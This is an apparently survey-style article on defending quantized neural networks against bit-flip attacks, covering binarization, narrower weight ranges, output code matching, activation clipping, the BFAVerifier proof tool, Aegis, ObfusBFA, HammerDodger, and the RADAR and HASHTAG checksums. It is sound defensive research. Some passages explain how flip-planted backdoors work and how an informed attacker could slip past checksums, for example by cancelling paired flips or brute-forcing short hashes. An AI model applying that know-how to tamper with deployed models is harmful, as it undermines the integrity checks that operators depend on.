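The improvement is large, since the 8-bit versions of these networks all fell to chance accuracy after 13 to 34 flips. Rakin, Yang and colleagues also claim that RA-BNN can "completely defeat" the attack, but they mean only that the network does not fall to chance accuracy within 5,000 flips. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 92.92% to 39.90% would still be useless for most purposes.

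The limit of 5,000 flips is based on an earlier Rowhammer attack that took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take seven months. That estimate is now out of date for some hardware. *GPUThor* caused more than ten times as many flips on one graphics card with error correction off, although not at chosen positions, so the limit should not be treated as fixed.

The two versions of the paper also report different results for the RA-BNN version of ResNet-20. The preprint gives 2,519 flips, more than twice the 1,150 in the 2025 paper, for a network with the same accuracy. In the preprint's test of a targeted attack that forces every image into one class, the RA-BNN version of ResNet-20 failed after 226 flips, while the plain binary network lasted for 529. So widening a network can make it more vulnerable to some attacks. The 2025 paper tests targeted attacks only on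 the other two CIFAR-10 networks.

### Narrowing the range

A defender can also keep eight bits per weight and reduce the range they cover. Halving the range halves the jump that an MSB flip causes. If the layer in the example covered weights up to 0.32 instead of 1.27, the scale would be about 0.0025, and an MSB flip would move a weight by 0.32 instead of 1.28. Any weight above 0.32 would have to shrink to 0.32.

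In *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges*, Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues (2023) present weight clipping-aware training, in which each layer's weight range is learned during training and made as narrow as accuracy allows. Chitsaz Zade Allaf's thesis, *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs* (2023), explains that a narrower range reduces rounding errors by making the quantization steps finer, but that some layers need a few large weights, and clipping those harms the network. He also flips random bits during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. Chitsaz and colleagues report that the method keeps accuracy close to the original and makes adversarial flips significantly less effective.

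An earlier project, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), combined a fixed limit on the weights with training on bit flips that were either random or chosen by an attack algorithm. Other researchers had doubted that training on chosen flips would help, but this project found that it improves robustness significantly. The original purpose was to save energy. Lowering a chip's voltage reduces its power use but causes random memory errors, so a network that tolerates those errors can run on less power. Defenders may therefore get some protection from techniques that hardware designers want anyway, although resistance to random errors alone is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

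Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to ignore small malicious changes to its input pictures. *Mind the Scaling Factors* found that networks trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to fail after hardware errors. The resilient and fragile networks also had very different quantization scales. This is consistent with the argument for narrow ranges, since a larger scale makes each flipped bit change a value more, but it doesn't prove that the scales caused the failures.

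### Overlapping codes for the classes

A smaller jump makes it harder to ruin a network. Output code matching deals with stealthy targeted attacks instead. An ordinary classifier has one output for each class, so an attacker can boost the output for "goose" and leave the rest mostly alone. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, instead give each class a code that spans several outputs, and the codes overlap. A toy version with four outputs might look like this:

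- hen: 1100
- goose: 1010
- duck: 0110

The classifier compares its outputs with each class's code and picks the closest match. To make it label a hen as a goose, the attacker has to lower the second output and raise the third. But the code for ducks also has a high second output, so lowering that output for all images would cause errors on ducks too. To avoid those errors, the attacker must find flips that lower the second output for hens but not for ducks, which is harder.

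This method fits better under hardening than under detection, where Kummer and colleagues list it. The network does not check its weights or raise an alarm, and errors on other classes reveal an attack only if somebody is watching for them. Özdenizci and Legenstein present the method as a way to improve robustness, and they found that it protects better than existing defenses that restrict the weights. It can be combined with those defenses and needs less training than binarization. An engineer can replace the output layer of a finished network and train it briefly to use the new codes.

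### Clipping abnormal activations

Range restriction limits a network's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. In Ranger, a 2021 method designed for accidental hardware faults, the engineer runs the network on ordinary data and records the highest and lowest values in each layer. The engineer then inserts an operation that clips any later value to those limits. If a layer's activations never exceeded 8 on that data and a flipped bit in a weight later drives one to 40, the next layer receives 8.

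Clipping activations requires no retraining and adds little computation. It is most useful for floating-point networks, where a flipped exponent bit can produce enormous activations. But it cannot restore the correct value. An activation that should have been 0.5 might be clipped to 8, which is still badly wrong. In an 8-bit network, where a single flip has a limited effect, many wrong activations will lie within the normal range and pass through unchanged. An attacker who knows the limits can also look for flips that stay inside them.

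### A high flip count is not a proof

The flip counts above all come from running a known attack. If progressive bit search ruins a network with 89 flips, the smallest set that would ruin it contains at most 89 flips and could contain only 10. Because the search picks one flip per round, it can miss combinations that do little damage until every flip is made. A defense can also raise the count by hindering this particular search without making the network more resistant to flips.

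A guarantee means that no set of up to n flips changes the network's answer to a given input. This is hard to achieve even for n = 1. In an example from *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, one flip in the first part of an 8-bit MobileNet-V2, a small classifier designed for phones, cuts its ImageNet accuracy from 71.1% to 0.2%.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which the researchers describe as the first tool that can prove such statements for quantized networks. The user chooses a network, an input and the number of bits that may flip within one parameter (a weight or a bias). The tool then tries to prove that the network will give the same answer whichever parameter the attacker picks and whichever of its bits flip. It can also attempt a proof for a region of inputs, such as a picture and every slightly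 altered version of it.

BFAVerifier checks many attacks at once because trying each one separately would take too long. For a network with 129,900 parameters of 8 bits each, there are about 21 million ways to flip up to four bits in a single parameter. Flipping one bit of a weight stored as 5 can change it to 4, 7, 1, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123. Seven of these values lie between 1 and 69, so the tool replaces the weight with that range and calculates the highest and lowest value that every later neuron could take. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, all seven flips are harmless. The tool analyzes −123 separately because ranges that include both positive and negative values give less precise results.

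For example, suppose the scale is 0.01 and this weight feeds directly into the score of the correct class. Suppose also that its input lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and that the correct class leads by at least 0.3 without the weight's contribution. Stored values from 1 to 69 add to the correct class's score, so it keeps its lead. A stored value of −123 could change the score by as much as −1.23 × 0.4 ≈ −0.49, which might erase the lead.

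The attack may still fail, because the lead may be much larger than 0.3 on the inputs where the damaged weight does the most harm. The calculation combines worst cases that might never occur together, so it can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, but it never shows an unsafe one as safe. When a range is too wide to prove anything, the tool splits it in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

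An exact method handles the remaining parameters. It describes the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables that select one parameter and one altered value. A standard optimization program then searches for an input and a set of flips that produce a wrong class, and either finds such an attack or shows that none exists. This can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. For networks that use certain smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, only the range calculation is available, so some cases remain undecided.

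On the 8-bit digit classifiers in the tests, the range method took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with about 488 hours for checking the attacks one by one.

### What the proofs cover

Zhang and colleagues tested plain quantized networks that read handwritten digits, and others that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Each task in the table asks about one network, one input region and a maximum number of flips in a single parameter. The tool had one hour per task:

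| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks, up to 1, 2 or 4 flips | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Six small 8-bit digit networks, 1 flip | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Two digit networks with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, each at 4 and 8 bits, up to 1, 2 or 4 flips | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |

Zhang and colleagues count a task as solved if their tool either proves safety or finds an attack. The tool solved 147 of the 165 aircraft tasks, but in 133 of those it found an attack, even though the undamaged networks provably satisfied the safety properties in all 165. In the small digit networks, a single flip could change the answer for 69 of the 120 images.

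The two larger digit networks did much better, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be more robust to this kind of attack. That is plausible, since one weight among 130,000 usually matters less than one among 8,000. But size isn't the only factor, because among the small networks, one with about 28,000 parameters was safe on all 20 test images, while one with about 52,000 was vulnerable on all 20.

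The largest networks with complete proofs have about 130,000 parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many as ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues also examined digit networks with up to 6 million parameters, but applied only the range method to them, and only to a random sample of parameters. Across all the digit networks, the method proved 95% to 99% of the sampled parameters safe. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that any whole network is safe, because that requires every parameter to be safe.

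The restriction to a single parameter matters more than network size. The proofs cover up to four flips inside one weight, but progressive bit search can spread its flips over many weights. Zhang and colleagues justify the restriction by noting that flipping several chosen bits in real memory is slow and often fails, but the usual threat model allows dozens of flips. Covering even two altered parameters in the 129,900-parameter network would raise the number of possible attacks from 21 million to about 220 trillion, and they leave that problem to future work.

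Three further conditions limit the proofs:

- They apply to the inputs the user specified. A proof for 20 images says nothing about the next one, and a proof for every possible picture is impossible, because some pictures lie right on the border between two classes.
- The tested networks store their biases as small integers too, whereas many real networks keep them in high precision.
- The tested networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from the entire previous layer. The method can handle convolutional networks, but it becomes less precise, because each filter weight affects many places in the image at once.

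When BFAVerifier cannot prove a network safe, it lists the parameters that might be vulnerable, often a tiny share of the total. A defender could then reserve more resource-intensive protections for those parameters. The listed parameters were concentrated in the early layers of the aircraft networks but in the middle layers of the small digit networks, so a general rule about which layers to protect would be unreliable. The list is complete only for attacks on a single parameter and for the inputs the user specified.

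In principle, the method suits binary weights well because each has only one possible wrong value, but none of the tested networks used them. So far, the evidence for binarization and clustering consists of flip counts rather than proofs.

### The cost of retraining, and what hardening leaves undone

Most of these defenses require retraining the network with the full training data and enough computing power. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) describes the retraining overhead of such methods as huge. Many organizations use networks that others trained and released, and they may have neither the data nor the budget to retrain them. Output code matching needs only a short round of additional training, and range restriction needs only some sample data, so both are more practical for a network that is already trained.

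The loss of accuracy is permanent, even if nobody ever attacks the network. The RA-BNN version of ResNet-18 misclassifies about eight more of every hundred ImageNet pictures than the 8-bit version. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss can be below one percentage point, which is easier to accept.

Hardening also does not reveal an attack or undo the damage. A hardened network with 100 flipped weight bits keeps working, perhaps slightly less accurately, and its operator has no reason to look for a problem. The flipped bits stay in memory until someone reloads the network, so an attacker who needs 1,150 flips instead of 20 can make them gradually. Ten flips a day would ruin the RA-BNN version of ResNet-20 in less than four months, unless a separate check detects the changes or the operator regularly loads a clean copy.

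## Does it help to hide or move the bits an attacker wants?

A defender can also make the harmful bits harder to find or hit, without making any flip less harmful. Random flips barely affect an 8-bit network, so if a defense turns aimed flips into nearly random ones, the network should survive most of them. Aegis does this by varying which layer gives the answer, while ObfusBFA and HammerDodger move the weights around in memory. All three worked well in their designers' tests, but their protection depends on something the attacker doesn't know or can't keep up with.

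### Aegis: answering from an unpredictable layer

Aegis is a defense against targeted attacks and backdoors. Binary weights can make these attacks easier. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in VGG-16 with up to 50 bit flips, and the network assigned 71.1% of the CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger to the attacker's class. With binary weights, the figure rose to 90.4%.

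These attacks tend to concentrate their flips in one layer, often the last. Aegis lets the network answer before it reaches that layer:

1. An engineer attaches small extra classifiers to the inner layers. Each one learns to name the class from the activations at its point in the network. The original weights do not change, and training the extra classifiers is 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the whole network.
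2. The engineer also prepares these classifiers for an attack. On a copy of the network, a program flips the bits with the largest gradients. The classifiers then practice on activations from both the damaged copy and the intact network.
3. In use, the program draws three to five exits at random for each image. The first of these whose confidence passes a threshold, usually 90% or 95%, gives the answer. If none is confident enough, the deepest of them answers.

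The random draw is needed because an older early-exit design, which always considers every exit, is predictable. When VGG-16 used that design on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, more than 75% of the images left at three exits, so an attacker would know where to attack. With random draws, the images were spread almost evenly across all the exits.

Wang and colleagues tested two networks on four image datasets, with a limit of 50 bit flips. The table gives the average success rate over the eight combinations. The informed attacker knows everything about Aegis except the random draws, and includes the extra classifiers when searching for bits to flip.

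| Attack | No defense | Aegis | Aegis, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT (backdoor, flips in the last layer) | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| ProFlip (backdoor, flips in any layer) | 88% | 22% | 37% |
| TA-LBF (misclassifies one chosen image) | 81% | 10% | 31% |

Aegis helps whether or not the attacker knows the method, but knowing it roughly doubles or triples the attacker's success rate. Some individual results are also worse than the averages. On CIFAR-10, the informed version of TA-LBF still succeeded 60.8% of the time against ResNet-32. Allowing more bit flips also helps the attacker. When Wang and colleagues allowed 500 on VGG-16, even the uninformed version of ProFlip succeeded 58.3% of the time, although the other two attacks stayed below 13%.

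They also flipped ten bits in real memory with Rowhammer. The backdoor worked on 77.8% of triggered images without Aegis and on 2.0% with it, but they did not design this attack to get around the defense.

Aegis lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. The extra classifiers enlarge a small ResNet-32 from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes and VGG-16 from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes. Because most images exit early, the networks ran in about half their usual time on two small devices.

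Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested Aegis independently in *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a student project at the University of Toronto, and found weaknesses in both the random exits and the extra training. They ran it on handwritten digits, which are so easy to classify that the early classifiers were already confident and most images left ResNet-32 in its first layers. An attacker who knows what kind of images a network receives could exploit this. Wang and colleagues had tuned the threshold and the number of draws for each set of images to keep the exits evenly spread, and an engineer would probably have to repeat that tuning for new data.

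Saragih and colleagues also replaced the training on simulated flips with ordinary data augmentation, training on rotated, blurred or partly erased pictures. Models trained this way resisted ProFlip better in all four comparisons, though mostly by small margins. The simulated flips may therefore matter less than the variety they add to the training data.

### ObfusBFA: moving the targets with dummy parts

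An attacker who has a copy of a network can calculate how far each critical bit lies from the start of the weights. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) makes those calculated positions wrong by inserting dummy neurons and layers, which take up memory without changing the result. A dummy neuron's weights are all zero, as are the weights connecting it to the next layer. A dummy layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix, which leaves the input unchanged.

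Suppose a critical weight is number 1,000 in memory and the defender inserts 144 dummy weights ahead of it. The critical weight is now number 1,144, and a flip aimed at number 1,000 hits a different weight, which probably matters much less.

The program first ranks the weights by their gradients. It inserts a random number of dummy parts before the critical weights and, with a lower probability, elsewhere. It then lists the critical addresses again and starts over if any was on the old list. The layout changes each time the network loads. Yan and colleagues suggest changing it about every 10 minutes, since a Rowhammer attack can take hours.

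Without an attack, the defense changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Ten aimed bit flips reduced an undefended ResNet-50 from 75.84% to 0.10% accuracy on ImageNet, but the defended network stayed at 75.85%. Thirty flips reduced ResNet-20 from 85.36% to 11.46% without the defense and to 82.53% with it, so the misdirected flips still did some harm. Three targeted attacks on five networks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time without the defense. With it, the highest success rate was 21.4%, and most were below 10%. The defense made ResNet-20 take 6.6% longer to run.

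ObfusBFA also protects program code. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, one at a time. Only 85 reversals reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. The defense moves the vulnerable jumps by inserting instructions that do nothing. It also covers networks compiled into standalone programs. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, who built a rival system called BitShield, say earlier defenses could not protect these networks. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, ObfusBFA stopped all the attacks on a compiled ResNet-50 and BitShield stopped 97.9%. BitShield added 8.22% to the running time, while ObfusBFA added nothing.

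To test an informed attacker with a larger flip budget, Yan and colleagues flipped the bit at each old address and all its neighbors up to 11 places on either side. For ResNet-20, this meant up to 690 flips instead of 30. Its accuracy stayed between 76% and 82%, depending on the width of the range, while ResNet-32's fell from 84.38% to about 75–77%. Targeted attacks succeeded at most 22.9% of the time. In a similar test on program code, accuracy did not fall, but crashes and timeouts became more common, so an attacker could still interrupt the service.

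This test shows that the networks tolerate several hundred badly aimed flips. It is weaker evidence that an attacker cannot find the moved bits, because the attacker searched only next to the old addresses. One dummy filter of 3 × 3 weights over 16 channels has 144 weights, so a critical bit can easily move far outside the area searched. An attacker who guessed likely distances, or read the new layout from memory, might do much better.

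### HammerDodger: reshuffling every second

*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) moves the weights without adding anything. The order of the channels in a layer doesn't matter as long as the next layer reads them in the same order, so HammerDodger shuffles them about once a second. A shuffle takes 2.4 milliseconds for ResNet-20 and 14.4 for ResNet-18, and the defense reduces the number of images processed per second by about 1%.

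This design relies more on speed than on secrecy. Gongye and colleagues assume the attacker can locate the moved bits immediately but still needs dozens of seconds to arrange the memory for a flip. By then the bits have moved again. DNN-Defender, which swaps memory rows in hardware, uses the same principle. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break it on a chip whose bits flip after 4,000 accesses.

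The number of possible orders overstates the protection against an attacker who aims at the old positions. Sixteen channels can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways, but any given channel has a 1 in 16 chance of landing in its old place. Gongye and colleagues tried 4,000 shuffles per network. Average accuracy stayed high, but the worst cases fell far below it because some flips still hit sensitive weights. They therefore added a monitor that reloads a clean copy from disk when the network's outputs drift too far.

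### When are random flips harmless?

ObfusBFA and HammerDodger both assume that a random flip does almost no damage. The evidence for this is fairly good for 8-bit weights. In the HammerDodger tests, ten aimed flips reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 92.6% to about 10%, while random flips barely affected it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that protecting the most critical 1% of parameters was enough to defeat progressive bit search on every network tested, so the damage depends on a small part of the network.

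However, the risk grows with the number of flips. If a fraction p of the bits is critical and n flips land at random, then

chance of hitting at least one critical bit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Yan and colleagues put the share of critical bits below 0.01%. If it were exactly 0.01%, the chance of hitting at least one critical bit would be 0.5% with 50 random flips, 5% with 500 and 39% with 5,000. One hit may not ruin a quantized network, but because the odds rise with the number of flips, a defense that works against 50 may fail against thousands.

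The share also varies between networks. HammerDodger's larger networks, trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, were more sensitive than its ResNet-20, and the monitor began to reload them often after only one to three flips. Floating-point weights are a clearer exception, since one random flip in an exponent can do serious damage. Abumandour and colleagues found in 2026 that random flips in the high-precision tensors are very harmful even in quantized networks. Moving the weights does not stop an attacker who is willing to flip any bit in those tensors.

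### Secrecy compared with a limit on damage

Hiding a weight can make an attack unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't limit how much a bit flip can change that weight. If the attacker learns the current layout in time to use it, the original attack will work again. Narrowing a layer's range does limit how much an MSB flip can change a weight, even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

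*SANAI* (2026), a method that embeds error-correcting codes in the weights, offers two guarantees, only one of which depends on a secret. The first uses a secret key to scatter neighboring weights among different groups, so that an attacker who doesn't know the arrangement is unlikely to flip enough bits in any one group to overload its code. The second holds even if the key leaks. If a group contains no more weights than the number of errors its code can correct, the code can repair the group after an attacker flips the sign bit of every weight in it.

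Yan and colleagues reply that their method does not need to be secret, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a cryptographic system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. In ObfusBFA, the random numbers that determine the layout serve as the key, and the program draws new ones each time. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker knows everything about Aegis except the random draws.

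Research on a related problem supports this reply. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a defense that uses a fixed rule to disturb the signals an attacker measures. Attackers who trained against the rule regained some accuracy, in one case going from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper concludes that a fixed public rule is only obfuscation, and that a fresh secret pattern for every run is more likely to withstand attackers who adapt.

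The reply is convincing about disclosure of the method. But unlike a well-kept key, ObfusBFA's layout sits in the same memory that the attacker is tampering with. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the altered network, whereas Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker can read memory. Abumandour and colleagues note that Rowhammer attacks have leaked information as well as changed it. If the layout leaks, ObfusBFA has to change it before the attacker can finish, so it then relies on speed, as HammerDodger does.

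Aegis is better protected against such leaks because it makes each draw after the flips are in place, so the attacker cannot read the choice in advance. This protects a single request better than a system the attacker can query repeatedly, since an informed attacker can damage several exits at once and wait for a favorable draw. If each attempt independently had a 37% chance of success, the average for informed attackers using ProFlip, five attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because the attack might fail on some images at nearly every exit.

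## How do checksums and hashes reveal changed weights, and what can slip past them?

A signature check can show the operator that an attack has taken place, which hardening and hiding do not. It compares a short value computed from the weights in memory with a stored reference. If the two differ, something has changed. If they match, the weights are probably intact, but some changes can go undetected because many different sets of weights produce the same short value.

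### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) split each layer's weights into groups of equal size and give each group a two-bit signature. The computer adds up the stored integers in the group to get a sum, M, and then calculates:

- S_A = floor(M ÷ 256) mod 2
- S_B = floor(M ÷ 128) mod 2

"Floor" means rounding down, and "mod 2" is the remainder after dividing by 2. In binary, S_A and S_B are two neighboring bits of M, so the hardware can read them without dividing.

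Consider a group with the weights 5, −3, 12 and −7:

- The clean weights give M = 7 and the signature 00.
- Flipping the MSB of 5 turns it into −123, so M falls to −121. Both divisions now round down to −1, which is odd, so the signature becomes 11 and the check catches the flip.
- Flipping the MSB of −3 as well turns it into 125. M returns to 7 and the signature to 00, so the check misses both flips.

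Each MSB flip raises or lowers M by 128, so an odd number of flips in one group always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and change neither S_A nor S_B, so an attacker who knows the formula could choose such pairs to avoid detection.

RADAR therefore uses a secret mask, which determines whether each weight is added or subtracted. If the mask negates −3, the clean sum is 5 + 3 + 12 − 7 = 13, and the signature is still 00. The two flips change the sum to −123 − 125 + 12 − 7 = −243 and the signature to 10, so the check detects them.

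The mask keeps the attacker from knowing which pairs of flips will cancel, but some still do. Because its signs are random, two MSB flips in the same group go undetected half the time. Against the standard attack, the mask may slightly weaken detection. In tests on ResNet-18, 897 of 1,000 chosen flips changed an MSB from 1 to 0, which always raises the weight by 128. Without a mask, two such increases add up instead of canceling, so S_A would catch nearly every pair.

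A second measure, interleaving, makes it less likely that two flips land in the same group. Each group consists of weights spaced evenly through the layer rather than adjacent ones. For example, if a layer has 128 weights in eight groups, the first group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The defender can keep the spacing secret and vary it between layers. The secrecy matters because the mask's key has only 16 bits per layer, so the signs repeat in groups of more than 16 weights. An attacker who learned the spacing could then find pairs of flips that cancel whatever the key is.

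### Why the signature watches the highest bits

Li and colleagues designed the signature around the bits that progressive bit search tends to flip. They ran the attack 100 times on each of two networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flipped bits in ResNet-20 were most significant bits (MSBs), as were 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. A check that reliably catches MSB flips therefore catches most of this attack's flips.

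The check is less reliable for lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit moves M by 64, which changes the signature only if M crosses a multiple of 128. In the unmasked example, flipping that bit in the 5 gives 69 and raises M from 7 to 71, so the signature stays at 00. Flipping the same bit in the −7 gives −71 and lowers M from 7 to −57, which crosses 0 and changes the signature to 11. On average, the check detects about half of the flips in the second-highest bit, a quarter in the next bit down, and only one in 128 in the lowest bit.

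An adaptive attacker could avoid the MSBs but would need more flips. According to Li and colleagues, about 30 flips in second-highest bits damage ResNet-20 as much as ten MSB flips do. If those 30 flips landed in different groups and each had an even chance of escaping detection, all of them would escape in about one in a billion attacks. The check would almost certainly raise an alarm, but it would locate only about half of the flips. Adding a third signature bit, floor(M ÷ 64) mod 2, catches any single flip in a second-highest bit and increases signature storage by half.

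### How much of an attack RADAR finds

With interleaving, RADAR found an average of about 9.6 out of ten flips in ResNet-18 over 100 attacks. Interleaving matters more as the groups get larger. Without interleaving, the check found nearly all ten flips in ResNet-20 when the groups were small, but only about seven when each group had 64 weights, because two flips then shared a group more often.

A check can miss some flips and still detect the attack, because a single mismatch raises the alarm. Li and colleagues simulated a million attacks, each flipping ten random MSBs in a layer of 512 weights. About one attack in 100,000 went undetected with groups of 32 weights, and about one in a million with groups of 16. Kummer and colleagues later tested RADAR on networks that process graphs, using attacks of up to 55 flips. It detected nearly every attack. Against an attack designed for such networks,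 though, it found less than 90% of the individual flips, and the missed flips matter mainly for repair.

Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the checksum. To the usual ten flips in ResNet-20, they added ten more flips chosen to cancel the changes in the sums. Detection stayed near its usual level with interleaving but fell sharply without it. The attacker did not know the mask or the spacing, so this result depends on keeping both secret.

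The signatures for ResNet-18 take up 5.6 KB, because groups of 512 weights give about 23,000 signatures of two bits each. In a simulation of a small eight-core processor, the check added 0.58% to the running time without interleaving and 1.83% with it. The paper's headline overhead of less than 1% therefore excludes interleaving, although its detection rate of 9.6 out of 10 includes it. For ResNet-20, a much smaller network with groups of eight weights, the check with interleaving added 5.27%.

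### HASHTAG: a stronger hash for selected layers

RADAR checks every layer with a weak signature, whereas *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes a stronger 8-bit signature for only the few layers an attacker is most likely to target.

HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which takes in the weights one at a time. It relies on a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. At each step, the computer combines the current hash with the next weight using XOR, an operation that gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and looks up the result in the table. The entry it finds becomes the new hash:

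new hash = table[old hash XOR next weight]

A toy version uses the numbers 0 to 3, starts from 0, and has a table that turns 0 into 2, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1:

- The clean weights 1 and 3 give the hash 1.
- If the first weight changes to 2, the hash becomes 2, and the check catches the change.
- If the second weight also changes, from 3 to 0, the hash returns to 1, and the check misses both changes.

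Since every number appears in the table exactly once, two different hashes can never become the same again while the remaining weights are unchanged. HASHTAG therefore always catches a change to a single weight in a layer. If several weights change, exactly one value of the last changed weight would cancel the earlier changes. With 256 possible values, the chance of escape is about 1 in 256, or 0.4%. In a simulation with 2 to 16 random changes among 1,000 values, the measured rate settled at that level. (The paper gives the chance that all the changed layers escape as its "lower bound" on detection, but the chance of detection is one minus this number.)

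Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows the algorithm and which layers it covers, but not the order in which the computer reads the weights.

### Which layers to check

HASHTAG chooses the layers by estimating how much reversing a weight's sign would change the loss. The reversal changes the weight by twice its size, so the estimate is proportional to weight × gradient. HASHTAG squares this estimate and averages the five highest scores in each layer. The score is a rough guide because it is low for weights near zero, which attackers often choose. Still, in ResNet-20 the two highest-scoring layers were the two that progressive bit search hit most often.

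The tests consisted of 50 runs of that attack on each of six networks:

| Network | Layers | Hashed layers needed to detect all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 5 |

Hashing three layers detected 96.2% of attacks on MobileNetV2. That network collapses after an average of three bit flips, so an attack changes few layers and is easier to miss.

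These numbers show that HASHTAG predicts the standard attack well, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who avoids the hashed layers. The threat model lets the attacker know which layers are hashed, which in ResNet-18 would leave 19 of the 21 layers available. An attack can also miss the hashed layers without trying to avoid them. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) describes an attack that ranks weights by size instead of gradient and argues that it exposes a different set of layers. The paper suggests also using weight size to choose which layers to hash, but that would only cover one more known attack. A full check doesn't depend on predicting the attack, but it has to include every parameter, and Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defenses check only the weights.

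### The odds that a change escapes a hash

A hash of b bits has 2^b possible values. If it spreads inputs evenly over them, a random change is equally likely to produce any value, and only one of these matches the reference:

chance of escape = 1 ÷ 2^b = 2^(−b)

This gives 1 in 256 for 8 bits, 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits, about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits, and about 1 in 10^77 for the 256 bits of a SHA-256 digest. RADAR's signatures follow the rule only when a group's weights change thoroughly, for example when a program overwrites them. One such group escapes detection a quarter of the time, but the chance that ten all escape is only about one in a million.

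Kummer and colleagues tested the rule by shortening the output of Blake2b, a modern cryptographic hash. With 8 bits, it missed 0.66% of single flips, 0.44% of attacks with five flips and 0.22% of attacks with ten, while the rule predicts 0.39% in each case. Each rate comes from only a handful of misses in roughly 1,000 trials, so the differences are probably chance. With 16 or 24 bits, it missed none. This is expected, because even at 16 bits the predicted miss rate is 1 in 65,536, so a few thousand trials would usually produce no misses.

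The formula applies only if the attacker chooses flips without regard to the hash. An attacker who has the weights and knows the hash function can calculate how any flip will change the hash. Keeping the reference in secure storage does not prevent this, because the attacker can compute the same value from the same weights. The attacker could start with damaging flips and add different harmless ones until the hash matches. For a 32-bit hash, this takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. ResNet-18 has far more pairs of extra bits to try flipping than that.

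A defender can prevent such a search with a secret, as RADAR and HASHTAG do, or with a full-length cryptographic hash. NIST, the US standards institute, expects an approved hash function to have second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody given one input can feasibly find another with the same hash. Here the given input is the clean network, and the attacker would have to find a tampered network with the same hash.

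In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used SHA-256 to protect temporary data that a language model keeps in memory. They argue that faster hashes would do, since bit flips change only a few bits. That is reasonable for accidents and for attackers who cannot choose their flips precisely. Under the usual threat model, however, attackers can choose them precisely, so a fast hash would also need a secret key.

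### Coverage, strength and cost

The table compares several ways of checking ResNet-18's weights. CRC, a checksum common in data transmission and storage, uses 13 bits per group of weights here, which is enough to detect any one or two flipped bits in the group.

| Check | What it covers | Stored reference | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASHTAG, two layers | 2 of 21 layers | 0.5 KB | 0.7 ms |
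| RADAR, groups of 512 | all weights, mainly MSBs | 5.6 KB | 60 ms |
| CRC, groups of 512 | every bit of every weight | 36.4 KB | 317 ms |
| SHA-256, one digest | every bit of every weight | 32 bytes | about 95 ms (estimate) |

The times come from different machines, so only those for RADAR and CRC are directly comparable. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but they compared the time each method adds as a share of the network's running time. ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds to run on their processor and 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation, so the same added time is a smaller share on their processor.

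The estimate for SHA-256 uses the speeds reported in *BridgeHammer*, where hashing time was proportional to network size. Hashing took 111 milliseconds for VGG-16, which has 14.3 mebibytes of weights, and 206 milliseconds for ResNet-50. Checking ResNet-50 before every image would therefore limit it to fewer than five images a second.

A single digest covers all the weights with the least storage, but it shows only that something has changed, not where. RADAR narrows the damage down to 512 weights out of 11.7 million, and HASHTAG to one layer. A defender who plans to reload the whole network doesn't need the location, but one who wants to repair only the damaged weights does, so Crossfire hashes rows and columns of weights.

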